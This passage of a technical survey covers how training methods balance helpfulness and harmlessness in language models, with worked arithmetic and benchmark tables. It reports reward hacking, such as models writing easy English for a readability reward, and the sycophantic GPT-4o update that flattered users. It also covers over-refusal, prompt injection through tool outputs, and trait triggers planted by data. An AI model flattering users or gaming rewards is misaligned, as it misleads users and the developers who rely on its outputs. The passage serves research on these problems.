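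Tan and colleagues selected examples by the kind of risk. Some prompts mention something dangerous without bad intent, and a model needs factual knowledge to handle them, such as knowing that acetomorphine is heroin while acetaminophen is a common painkiller. Other prompts express bad intent without explicitly dangerous content. About 3,000 examples of bad intent were enough, but safety on dangerous facts kept improving with more examples, up to 100,000. The team concluded that 10,000 factual examples and 3,000 about intent gave excellent safety, whereas an unsorted set needed at least 60,000 examples to reach its best results.

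In their main comparison, they added 1,000 examples that combined both risks. On hard prompts from a real search app, Llama 3 8B answered safely 90.2% of the time with the selected data and 77.6% with 60,000 unsorted examples. Its average score on general tests was 67.3 before training, 67.9 with the selected data and 59.8 with the larger set. But this comparison overstates the benefit of selection, because they also used a modified DPO loss with the selected data. The model trained on the larger set still scored slightly higher on two public safety tests (99.3% against 98.2%, and 95.2% against 93.5%).

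### Why some curves turn back

If one objective's score rises with the share of safety data and another's falls, their average can peak at an intermediate share, as it did for the small preference models. The U-shape that Fang and colleagues found needs a different explanation because it appears in the safety score alone.

Their sweep held the total number of examples fixed, so raising the safety share from 10% to 30% removed more than a fifth of the task examples. This is unlikely to have caused the drop in safety, because task data had been eroding safety and removing some of it should have helped. The researchers suggest that adding a lot of data introduces noise and makes the model worse at distinguishing what is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, who saw some curves reverse with Aegis, suggest that their selected examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the model overfitted to those.

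Fang and colleagues may also have run out of valuable examples. They drew half of their safety data from prompts that the model had originally answered unsafely, but only while enough of these were available. At higher shares of safety data, easier examples may have made up more of it. This would fit the steadier curve in Mou and colleagues' results, because they used the same 4,000 safety examples at every step and changed only the amount of general data. Fang and colleagues could test this explanation by repeating their sweep with equal numbers of hard and easy examples at each step.

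The results also depend on the model's starting point and the range of ratios tested. Meta began its sweep with a model that had only been pretrained and so had much safety to gain, and stopped at a 10% share, about where the curve found by Fang and colleagues turned. *Llama 2* therefore doesn't contradict *GR-SAP*. But Mou and colleagues still saw safety improve between 17% and 50%, so 10% is not a general optimum, only a share that worked for particular models, data and tasks.

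### Adjusting the ratio during training

Developers usually find a good ratio by training many models, which takes a lot of compute when there are many datasets. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the mix while a single model trains with DPO.

One method first trains a specialist model on each dataset and records its loss on every example. These losses show how well a model can do on each objective when trained for that objective alone. The method then trains a generalist on all the datasets and computes its excess loss on each example, which is the generalist's loss minus the specialist's, or zero if the generalist's loss is lower. Training aims to reduce the average excess loss on whichever dataset has the highest average.

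Suppose the generalist has a loss of 0.60 on helpfulness, where the specialist reached 0.58, and 0.30 on harmlessness, where the specialist reached 0.15. Harmlessness should get more weight even though its loss is lower, because it has more room to improve. Its excess loss over the specialist is 0.15, compared with 0.02 for helpfulness. The algorithm multiplies each dataset's weight by e^(step size × excess loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With a step size of 1, an equal mix becomes about 53% harmlessness and 47% helpfulness. The mix keeps shifting toward harmlessness at each update until the gap narrows.

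The method has two versions. One draws equally from every dataset and changes the weights on the losses. The other changes how often it draws from each dataset, and reserves a small share of draws for each so that none drops out. Corrado and colleagues compared both versions with training on all the data at once, where the larger datasets dominate, and with sampling equally from each dataset. The table gives the average benchmark scores for a 7-billion-parameter model.

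| Objectives | Before DPO | All data at once | Equal sampling | Adaptive weights | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and coding | 36.08 | 35.14 | 35.47 | 41.75 | 40.19 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 31.85 | 49.37 | 53.21 | 53.50 | 53.81 |
| All three | 39.18 | 50.95 | 44.96 | 54.38 | 53.18 |

For helpfulness and harmlessness, equal sampling achieved most of the gain. Every mixture produced nontoxic answers more than 99% of the time, so the differences were almost entirely in helpfulness. But equal sampling did badly when all three objectives were combined, and the score on one coding test fell from 49.9 before DPO to 27.7 after it. The adaptive methods did well in all three cases. They also beat averaging the specialists' parameters, which is an alternative to mixing the data.

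These results don't establish that an adaptive ratio beats the best fixed one, because Corrado and colleagues tested only two fixed mixes. Their method takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, which is enough to train two fixed mixes but not to run a full sweep. The method also doesn't determine how much helpfulness is worth giving up for harmlessness. It treats equal excess losses as equally bad and takes its targets from the specialists. The harmlessness specialist in this experiment was never toxic, but it was less helpful than the original model.

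A further experiment shows why sampling more examples can work better than raising their weight. It combined a safety dataset of 10,000 examples with ten copies of a 250-example coding dataset, and treated them as eleven separate tasks. The weighting version drew equally from all eleven, so it trained on only about 1,136 safety examples in one pass, whatever their weight. Its share of nontoxic answers never exceeded 90%. The sampling version drew safety examples more often, and its share quickly reached almost 100%.

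### When data effects do not add up

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where adding ordinary examples to a fixed set of unusual ones strengthened the effect of the unusual ones. This makes a ratio harder to choose, because a dataset's effect may depend on the other data in the mix and may not be proportional to its share.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples linked to a harmless trait, answering in German. The examples contained no German, but their prompts all shared one feature. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 examples of the same task without the trait or the feature. The new model answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the feature, and never otherwise. Longer training on the original 5,000 examples had no such effect. When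 they fixed the total at 30,000 examples and varied the mix, the rate of German answers was zero when none or all of the examples were linked to the trait, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

Their explanation is that the added examples provide a contrast. In the original data, the task and the feature always occur together, so those examples don't show which of them goes with the trait. The model tends to link the trait to the task, and because ordinary conversation doesn't include the task, the trait doesn't appear there. The added examples show the same task without the trait, so the feature becomes the better predictor of the trait, and the feature can occur in any conversation. The researchers saw the same pattern with other traits, including a harmful one, and in a small image classifier.

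Clarke and colleagues did not test the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same reasoning may apply to refusals. If every training prompt with the word "kill" is paired with a refusal, the data doesn't show whether the word or the intent is the reason to refuse. Adding harmless prompts with the same word would separate the two, which could improve harmlessness as well as reduce over-refusal. Similarly, when Meta trained its safety reward model, mixing in 10% helpfulness data especially improved the model's accuracy on pairs where both answers were safe.

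The effect depends on which examples a developer adds and how many. Clarke and colleagues found that it was strongest when the added examples closely matched the original task and format, while unrelated instructions weakened it. In one run with 100,000 trait-linked examples, a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the German trait without any contrasting data. A developer who tests each dataset separately can therefore miss an effect that appears only in the final mix.

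## Batch composition and effective weight

A data ratio of 90:10 gives two objectives a 90:10 influence on training only if their gradients are equally large. Suppose a batch has 90 helpfulness examples and 10 harmlessness examples, and the average gradient has length 1 for helpfulness and 9 for harmlessness. Helpfulness then contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the batch's gradient and harmlessness contributes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, so harmlessness has an effective weight of 50% with 10% of the data. If the lengths were swapped, its effective weight would be about 1%.

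Equal contributions to the update don't produce equal progress, because a step of a given size lowers a loss more where its gradient is steeper. If the two gradients are at right angles, progress on each objective is proportional to its data share times its squared gradient length. In the 50:50 case that gives 0.9 × 1² = 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 × 9² = 8.1 for harmlessness, so the harmlessness loss falls nine times as fast.

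### Gradient size

Real gradients can be this unequal. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO, sampling every task with equal probability. In runs that combined programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and questions about financial tables, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient. In runs with three kinds of mathematics, the squared length of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others, which makes the gradient itself up to about 5.7 times as long. If it were 5.7 times as long as each of the other two, arithmetic would have an effective weight of 74% with a third of the data.

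Programming had large gradients but was among the tasks that improved least, and arithmetic, which also had large gradients, improved least of the three mathematics tasks in the second half of training. A large gradient therefore didn't reliably show where the model had most to learn. When Wu and colleagues sampled tasks with large gradients more often, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score fell from 61.97 to 60.48 on the mixed tasks and from 69.67 to 66.00 on mathematics, though the 3-billion-parameter version gained slightly on mathematics. Neither rewards nor the length of prompts and answers explained the differences between tasks. None of the tasks involved harmlessness, so the experiments don't show whether helpfulness or harmlessness would dominate an equal mix.

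### Averaging by token or by example

A model's loss is a sum over tokens, and developers must choose how to average it. Suppose each of the 90 helpfulness answers has 400 tokens and each of the 10 refusals has 40. Averaging by example gives harmlessness 10% of the weight. Averaging by token gives it 1.1%, because the refusals make up 400 of the batch's 36,400 tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a single line of code determines which average is used, and that many people don't realize they are making this choice.

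Both choices have drawbacks. The original form of GRPO averages within each answer first, so each token in a long answer counts for less. *DAPO* (2025), which modifies GRPO, found that this penalized gibberish and repetition in very long answers too weakly, and switched to averaging by token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts supervised fine-tuning with averaging by token, then switches to averaging by conversation to reduce the dominance of long outputs. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) compromises by dividing each example's summed loss by the square root of its length. In the invented batch, this would give harmlessness 3.4% of the weight.

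These percentages assume that gradients are otherwise equal, but short answers may have larger ones. *LESS* (2024), a study of fine-tuning data selection, found that examples with shorter answers had larger gradients even after averaging over tokens, and produced larger updates. This is possibly because random differences between token gradients cancel out over a long answer. Short refusals could therefore have an effective weight above 10% when developers average by example. Wu and colleagues found no such pattern across their reinforcement learning tasks, so developers would have to measure the gradients in their own data.

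### Adam and separate batches

The Adam optimizer divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are, so multiplying the whole loss by 10 barely changes the update. Adam doesn't correct an imbalance between objectives, because it acts only after the batch has combined their gradients. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested this with three data sources whose values had very different scales. Adam made training faster and more stable overall, but the sources with larger scales still dominated.

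*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that Adam cancels an objective's loss weight on parameters that serve only that objective. Adam divides the gradient by an estimate of its usual size, and the weight multiplies both. The weight still matters for parameters that several objectives share. Language models normally have no separate output layers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so loss weights should keep most of their effect.

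Developers can also put the objectives in separate batches, for example nine helpfulness batches for each harmlessness batch. With plain gradient descent and very small steps, this has nearly the same effect as ten mixed batches. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, can make the results very different. In the earlier example, the helpfulness gradient has length 1 and the harmlessness gradient has length 9, at right angles to each other. If the clipping limit is 1, a mixed batch has a gradient of length 1.27, and clipping shrinks both contributions by the same factor, so the effective weights stay at 50:50. In separate batches, clipping cuts the harmlessness gradient from 9 to 1 and leaves the helpfulness gradients unchanged. The nine helpfulness steps and one harmlessness step are then the same length, which gives effective weights of 90:10.

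Separate batches also undo much of the effect of token averaging. A batch of refusals has few tokens, but the loss is averaged over that batch alone, so long helpfulness answers don't dilute its gradient. In the example with 400-token answers and 40-token refusals, the weight of harmlessness would rise from 1.1% back to 10%.

With Adam, the result depends on whether the objectives share its running averages. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that sharing them mixes the tasks' gradients, because each update also includes gradients from recent batches. Giving each task its own Adam optimizer avoids this, but then scaling a task's gradients has no effect. The paper's experiments therefore use separate optimizers and change each task's learning rate instead.

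### Objectives the model has already learned

An objective's effective weight also falls as the model learns it. In DPO this happens gradually, as the model ranks more pairs correctly by a wide margin. In GRPO it can happen abruptly, because a prompt contributes no reward gradient once all its answers earn the same reward. Suppose a batch has 50 harmlessness prompts and 50 helpfulness prompts. If the model answers 80% of the harmlessness prompts safely every time, and 20% of the helpfulness prompts have identical rewards, then 10 harmlessness prompts and 40 helpfulness prompts still contribute a reward gradient. Harmlessness therefore makes up 20% of the contributing prompts, although it makes up half the batch.

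*DAPO* discards prompts whose sampled answers all get the same reward and draws replacements. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that this keeps the batch full but overrepresents tasks with fewer such prompts. Their method instead fills a quota of informative prompts for each task, and shifts the quotas toward tasks with low rewards and little recent improvement. It uses rewards rather than the GRPO loss to judge which tasks are doing badly, because the loss can be zero whether every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 percentage points higher than with standard GRPO and 6 points higher than with *DAPO*, but the experiments covered only reasoning tasks.

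This loss of weight is partly self-correcting for harmlessness. If the model starts answering some harmful requests unsafely, rewards for those prompts vary again and the gradient returns. But the correction is weak while failures are rare. If 1% of answers are unsafe, about 92% of groups of eight contain no unsafe answer.

### Adding rewards in GRPO

When each answer has several rewards, developers commonly add them and let GRPO rescale the total into an advantage, which determines how strongly an update favors or discourages the answer. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that, for independent rewards and a large group of answers, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total.

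Suppose 99% of answers earn a harmlessness reward of 1 and half earn a helpfulness reward of 1, with 0 for the rest. The standard deviations are about 0.1 for harmlessness and 0.5 for helpfulness. For independent rewards the squares add, so the total has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 0.51. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.1/0.51 ≈ 0.20 with harmlessness and 0.5/0.51 ≈ 0.98 with helpfulness. Both rewards have the same range and the same nominal weight, yet the update follows helpfulness almost exactly. (If the rewards tend to move in opposite directions, the smaller correlation can even be negative.)

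Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't create this imbalance, because dividing every total by the same number leaves correlations unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues prove the same result for Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The division does fix the advantage's standard deviation at 1, so when one reward varies more, the others contribute less to the advantage.

Their method, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before summing them. In the example, both correlations become 1/√2, or about 0.71. This has the same effect as multiplying the harmlessness reward by five, but the developer doesn't have to know the multiplier in advance.

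The researchers tested MO-GRPO on English-to-Japanese translation, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese and got an almost perfect readability score. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A judge model rated MO-GRPO's translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

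Improving GRPO's reward achieved much of the same gain as switching to MO-GRPO. On translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. With an added penalty for using the wrong language, GRPO's rate fell to 1.2%. The judge then preferred its translations to the original model's 71.5% of the time, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

In a separate test with directly opposed rewards, MO-GRPO barely changed the model. The researchers count this as a success because both objectives mattered, but it also means training achieved very little. They tested no safety objective, and they warn that equal weighting may be wrong when one objective should take priority, such as safety over style.

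### Different rewards, same advantage

Adding rewards before rescaling can also erase differences between answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same.

GDPO, like MO-GRPO, rescales the rewards separately within the group before adding them. An answer that wins on one reward then gets +0.71, and one that wins on both gets +1.41. A final step rescales all the advantages in the batch together, so that adding more rewards doesn't keep making the updates larger.

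GDPO doesn't solve every case of collapse. When one yes-or-no reward is exactly the opposite of the other, their rescaled values are opposites too, so they cancel when added with equal weights. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All three totals are equal, so GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. They say that GDPO would keep non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward taken alone but not of their equally weighted sum. A harmful request whose answers are all either helpful or harmless, but never both, would therefore still provide no training signal.

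In tool-calling experiments, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model over five runs from 30.18% under GRPO to 32.81%, and the average share of correctly formatted answers from 76.33% to 80.66%. Removing GRPO's division instead left the model with no correctly formatted answers.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME, a difficult competition, fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO. The model had learned the easier goal of keeping answers short at the expense of accuracy.

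Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better: GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, and the share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% before training to 12.3%. Multiplying helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, has a similar effect. None of the GDPO experiments included a safety objective.

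### Later variants

Giving every reward equal influence can exaggerate small differences in a reward the model has nearly mastered. *SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) shows that GDPO can turn differences of 0.05 in an almost perfect reward into advantages of 1.41, comparable to those from a reward the model is still learning. *SAW* treats such small differences as noise and weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). On tool calling, this raised GDPO's overall accuracy from 33.82% to 34.02% for a small Qwen model and from 35.58% to 36.62% for a larger one.

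A similar method, SA-MRPO, reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that it achieved higher mathematical accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with gains of up to 5% on AIME. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that the model will preserve objectives it has already mastered.

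That is a serious limitation for harmlessness. When 99% of answers are harmless, the remaining variation may be what developers care about most, such as rare but dangerous failures. Both methods would reduce this objective's weight as if it were nearly finished. He and colleagues let developers multiply in a fixed priority for each reward, which could offset the reduction, but neither team tested a safety objective.

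Two papers from September 2026 did test objectives related to safety. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. The method sums the rewards as GRPO does, so the balance between rewards for a single prompt stays the same. It replaces GRPO's divisor with one based on the correlations between rewards but not their scales, which changes how much each prompt counts relative to others.

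On Agent Security Bench, a test the agents had not trained on, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 64.75% of ordinary tasks before training, 30.00% after GRPO and 59.75% after CorrGRPO. Its combined score for usefulness and security was 42.00% before training, 31.38% after GRPO and 47.88% after CorrGRPO. On AgentDojo, the training environment, however, GRPO had a slightly higher combined score than CorrGRPO for an 8-billion-parameter model (80.26% against 79.62%). Hu and colleagues compared CorrGRPO with GDPO on programming but not on security.

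Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested helpfulness and harmlessness directly in *ORPG*. Their method computes a separate gradient for each reward. When the gradients are compatible, it brings their lengths closer together before adding them, with a stronger adjustment the more closely their directions match. For example, one setting moves a length ratio of 9:1 toward 3:1. A separate rule alters gradients that conflict.

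The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 steps and averaged scores over three test sets and three training runs.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |
| ORPG without length balancing | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| ORPG without the conflict rule | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.193 | 6.695 |

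Balancing the gradient lengths accounted for most of ORPG's gain in both scores. The researchers recorded no conflicts when they added the gradients without balancing them, so a method that only corrects conflicts would have changed almost nothing. Because both scores rose together, the other methods must have left the model behind the Pareto front, at least after 100 steps. The result comes from one small model, but it is direct evidence that effective weight can matter for helpfulness and harmlessness even when their gradients agree.

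The methods would treat the earlier example, in which 99% of answers are harmless and half are helpful, very differently. The shares below, which are calculated from the formulas rather than measured, compare the standard deviation that each reward contributes to the advantage in a group large enough to include some unsafe answers.

| Method | Share for harmlessness | Tested on a safety-related objective |
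|---|---|---|
| GRPO with summed rewards | 17% | Yes, as a comparison |
| MO-GRPO and GDPO | 50% | Not in their own papers; GDPO in the ORPG paper |
| SAW added to GDPO | 9% | No |
| SA-MRPO, standard strength | 2% | No |
| CorrGRPO | 17% | Yes, agent security |
| ORPG | Depends on the gradients | Yes, harmlessness |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

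OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing reward's weight stays the same. Suppose the only reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, so its correlation with the advantage is 1. Adding an independent reward with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the total reward's standard deviation to 0.5 and lowers that correlation to 0.8. Rescaling each reward to the same standard deviation would not prevent this, since going from two independent rewards to three would still lower each one's correlation from 0.71 to 0.58.

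OpenAI did not publish its weights or its training algorithm, so this arithmetic illustrates the mechanism but can't show how much the mechanism contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the new reward while keeping the other changes. It said only that each change had looked beneficial on its own and may have contributed to the combined result.

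OpenAI's standard checks did not catch the sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so the company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

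## Gradient conflict and the methods that correct it

An objective's effective weight depends on the size of its gradient. Direction also matters, because two objectives with equally large gradients can push the parameters in opposing directions.

### What a negative inner product means

Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of two losses, L₁ and L₂. A training step subtracts η × d from the parameters, where d is the update and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. If the step is small, each loss changes by approximately

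change in Lᵢ = −η⟨gᵢ, d⟩.

The inner product ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. If it is positive, the loss falls.

Suppose a step uses only the first objective's gradient, so d = g₁. L₁ then falls by η|g₁|², where |g₁| is the length of the gradient, and L₂ changes by −η⟨g₁, g₂⟩. If ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is negative, L₂ rises, which is called gradient conflict. The conflict is mutual, because a step with d = g₂ changes L₁ by the same amount. Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

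If the losses L₁ and L₂ have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2), the inner product of the gradients is −1 and their lengths are 1 and 2.24, so their cosine is about −0.45. With a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient descent step on L₁ lowers L₁ by 0.01 and raises L₂ by the same amount.

Two gradients can conflict without the combined step making either objective worse. The sum here is (0, 2), which lowers L₂ by 0.04 and leaves L₁ unchanged. If g₂ were twice as long, the sum would be (−1, 4) and L₁ would rise. In general, an equally weighted sum harms an objective only if the other objective has a longer gradient. If the lengths are equal, the sum helps both objectives unless the gradients are exactly opposite. Balancing gradient lengths can therefore prevent this harm without changing either gradient's direction.

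All of this holds only for small steps. A larger step can raise a loss even when the gradients agree.

### MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad

The main methods for correcting conflict come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. The oldest is the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and Ozan Sener and Vladlen Koltun brought to deep multi-task learning in 2018. MGDA computes one gradient per objective, considers every weighted average of them, and uses the shortest one as the update. For two conflicting gradients, the weight on g₁ is

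(|g₂|² − ⟨g₁, g₂⟩) / |g₁ − g₂|².

In the example this is (5 + 1)/8 = 75%, and the update is (0.5, 0.5). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.5, so both losses fall at the same rate. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step improves every objective, and MGDA stops. Such a point is called Pareto stationary.

Equal progress isn't always desirable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that it slows improvement on an objective that is far from optimal when another is almost there. If g₁ shrank to (0.1, 0), perhaps because the first objective was nearly optimal, MGDA would give it 98% of the weight, and both losses would barely change.

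PCGrad, from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, changes only gradients that conflict. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. Projecting g₁ gives

g₁ − (⟨g₁, g₂⟩ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (0.8, 0.4).

Projecting g₂ in the same way gives (0, 2), so the update is (0.8, 2.4). With more than two objectives, PCGrad repeats the projection for each gradient against the others, taken in random order.

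Yu and colleagues say that conflicting gradients are not harmful on their own, because following the average gradient still lowers the average loss. They expect harm when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The small-step formula then overestimates the gain for the dominant objective and underestimates the harm to the other.

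Their proof that PCGrad can beat a plain step reflects this. It requires high curvature, a large enough step, and a cosine between the gradients no higher than −2|g₁||g₂| / (|g₁|² + |g₂|²). For gradients of lengths 1 and 9, that threshold is −0.22. For the gradients in the example, the threshold is −0.75, and the cosine of −0.45 is too high to meet it. PCGrad might still beat a plain step there, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

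*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, which adjusts the average gradient to give the worst-off objective the most progress. The adjustment can be at most c times as long as the average gradient. In the example, the average is (0, 1), so with c = 0.5 the update can move up to 0.5 from it in any direction, and the best choice is (0.5, 1). Setting c to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows without limit the direction approaches MGDA's. CAGrad finds the update by solving an equivalent problem with only one unknown per objective, so it doesn't have to search over all the parameters.

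The table compares the updates at the same step length because their raw lengths differ and an optimizer such as Adam largely removes that difference.

| Method | Update | Progress on objective 1 | Progress on objective 2 | Weights that give the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.00 | 50% and 50% |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.32 | 1.58 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0.45 | 1.34 | 67% and 33% |
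| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 75% and 25% |

The methods also differ in where they stop. If the gradients are exactly opposite, such as (1, 0) and (−3, 0), MGDA and PCGrad both give a zero update, while a plain sum keeps improving the second objective and worsening the first. Liu and colleagues object that MGDA and PCGrad can therefore settle at any point on the Pareto front, depending on where training began, and give the developer no control over the balance. (Yu and colleagues note that noise makes exactly opposite gradients unlikely in practice.) With c below 1, CAGrad instead converges to a stationary point of the average loss, as ordinary gradient descent does, though by a different path.

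### The dispute over weighted sums

As the last column of the table shows, a developer could have taken any of these steps with a weighted sum. The methods differ from an ordinary weighted sum because they choose new weights at every step. Researchers disagree about whether this produces a better model than good fixed weights would.

Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both reported that correcting gradient conflict improves performance. In multi-task reinforcement learning, PCGrad outperformed earlier approaches by more than 30 percentage points. Two papers from 2022 challenged such results. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added the losses with equal weights and used standard regularization, which matched or beat the specialized methods on popular supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks. In *Do Current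 Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues found in large experiments on language and vision tasks that the specialized methods did no better than ordinary weighted averages could. These papers are good evidence that earlier comparisons used weak baselines, but neither tested the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Defenders of the specialized methods reply that no fixed weights can reach a balance that lies in a dent in the Pareto front, like that of the imaginary model that scored 74 and 76. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved that weighted sums can miss points on the front even with linear models, if the models are too small to fit every task, and that the missed points tend to be the balanced ones. Li and colleagues cite this result in support of GAPO, their method for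 language models. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) make a similar argument for their own method in *MGDA-Decoupled*.

The first of several premises behind this reply is that the front has a dent where the developer wants to be. That is doubtful for a language model with enough capacity if only average scores matter. A system that picked at random between the earlier models A (90 and 60) and C (60 and 92) for each request would average 75 and 76, at least as good on both scores as the model in the dent. A single flexible network could learn the same mixture of answers. Dents therefore matter mainly when the network is too limited to do this, the case Hu and colleagues studied, or when developers care about more than averages. For example, they might well reject a model that answers dangerous requests at random.

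The reply also depends on the specialized method reaching the dent and staying there. MGDA could do so because it stops at any Pareto stationary point, but it might equally stop somewhere else on the front. CAGrad with c below 1 has the same stationary points as the average loss, so the argument gives little reason to prefer it. A developer who wants a balance inside a dent can more simply combine the rewards non-linearly, for example by multiplying them.

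A better argument for CAGrad is that it might get closer to the target in a limited number of steps. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate this with two invented losses, one with a steep, curved valley, that share the same best point and so involve no tradeoff. Their method came within 0.01 of the best point in 265 steps, while an equally weighted sum took 1,201. Standard MGDA stalled at the bottom of the valley, where the second loss had almost no gradient and so received nearly all the weight. The example proves that the problem can occur, but a special method may not be needed to fix it, since tuning the weights or the learning rate might have helped the sum too.

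### Tests on language models

Three recent methods bring these ideas to language models. The table shows how each compared with a weighted sum.

| Method | Models | Weighted-sum baseline | Result against that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Mistral-7B | None in the main comparison | Not measured |
| P-GAPO, with chosen weights | Mistral-7B | Four settings, from 20% to 80% helpfulness | Mostly better at 40% and 60%, slightly worse at 20% and 80% |
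| RACO | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B | Five settings, from 20% to 80% helpfulness | Better tradeoffs overall, but mixed win rates |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | Equal weights only | About one percentage point better |

#### GAPO

GAPO, from Li and colleagues, rescales the gradients before applying MGDA. One version (p = 1) divides each gradient by its length, and another (p = 2) divides it by the length squared. The researchers trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness with reinforcement learning and scored its answers with the same reward models used in training.

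| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Unmodified MGDA did about as well as adjusting the reward weights during training. On a second set of test prompts, adjusting the weights did better on both scores (12.37 and 8.54, against 10.90 and 8.22 for MGDA). GAPO with p = 1 beat both methods on both sets, and also did well when GPT-4o judged the answers.

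That gain probably has little to do with correcting conflict. When two gradients have the same length, their shortest weighted average is the midpoint. With two objectives, GAPO with p = 1 therefore adds the rescaled gradients with equal weights, whether or not they conflict. P-GAPO does the same with weights the developer chooses. Both results are evidence that balancing gradient lengths helps, which also accounted for most of the gain in the ORPG experiments.

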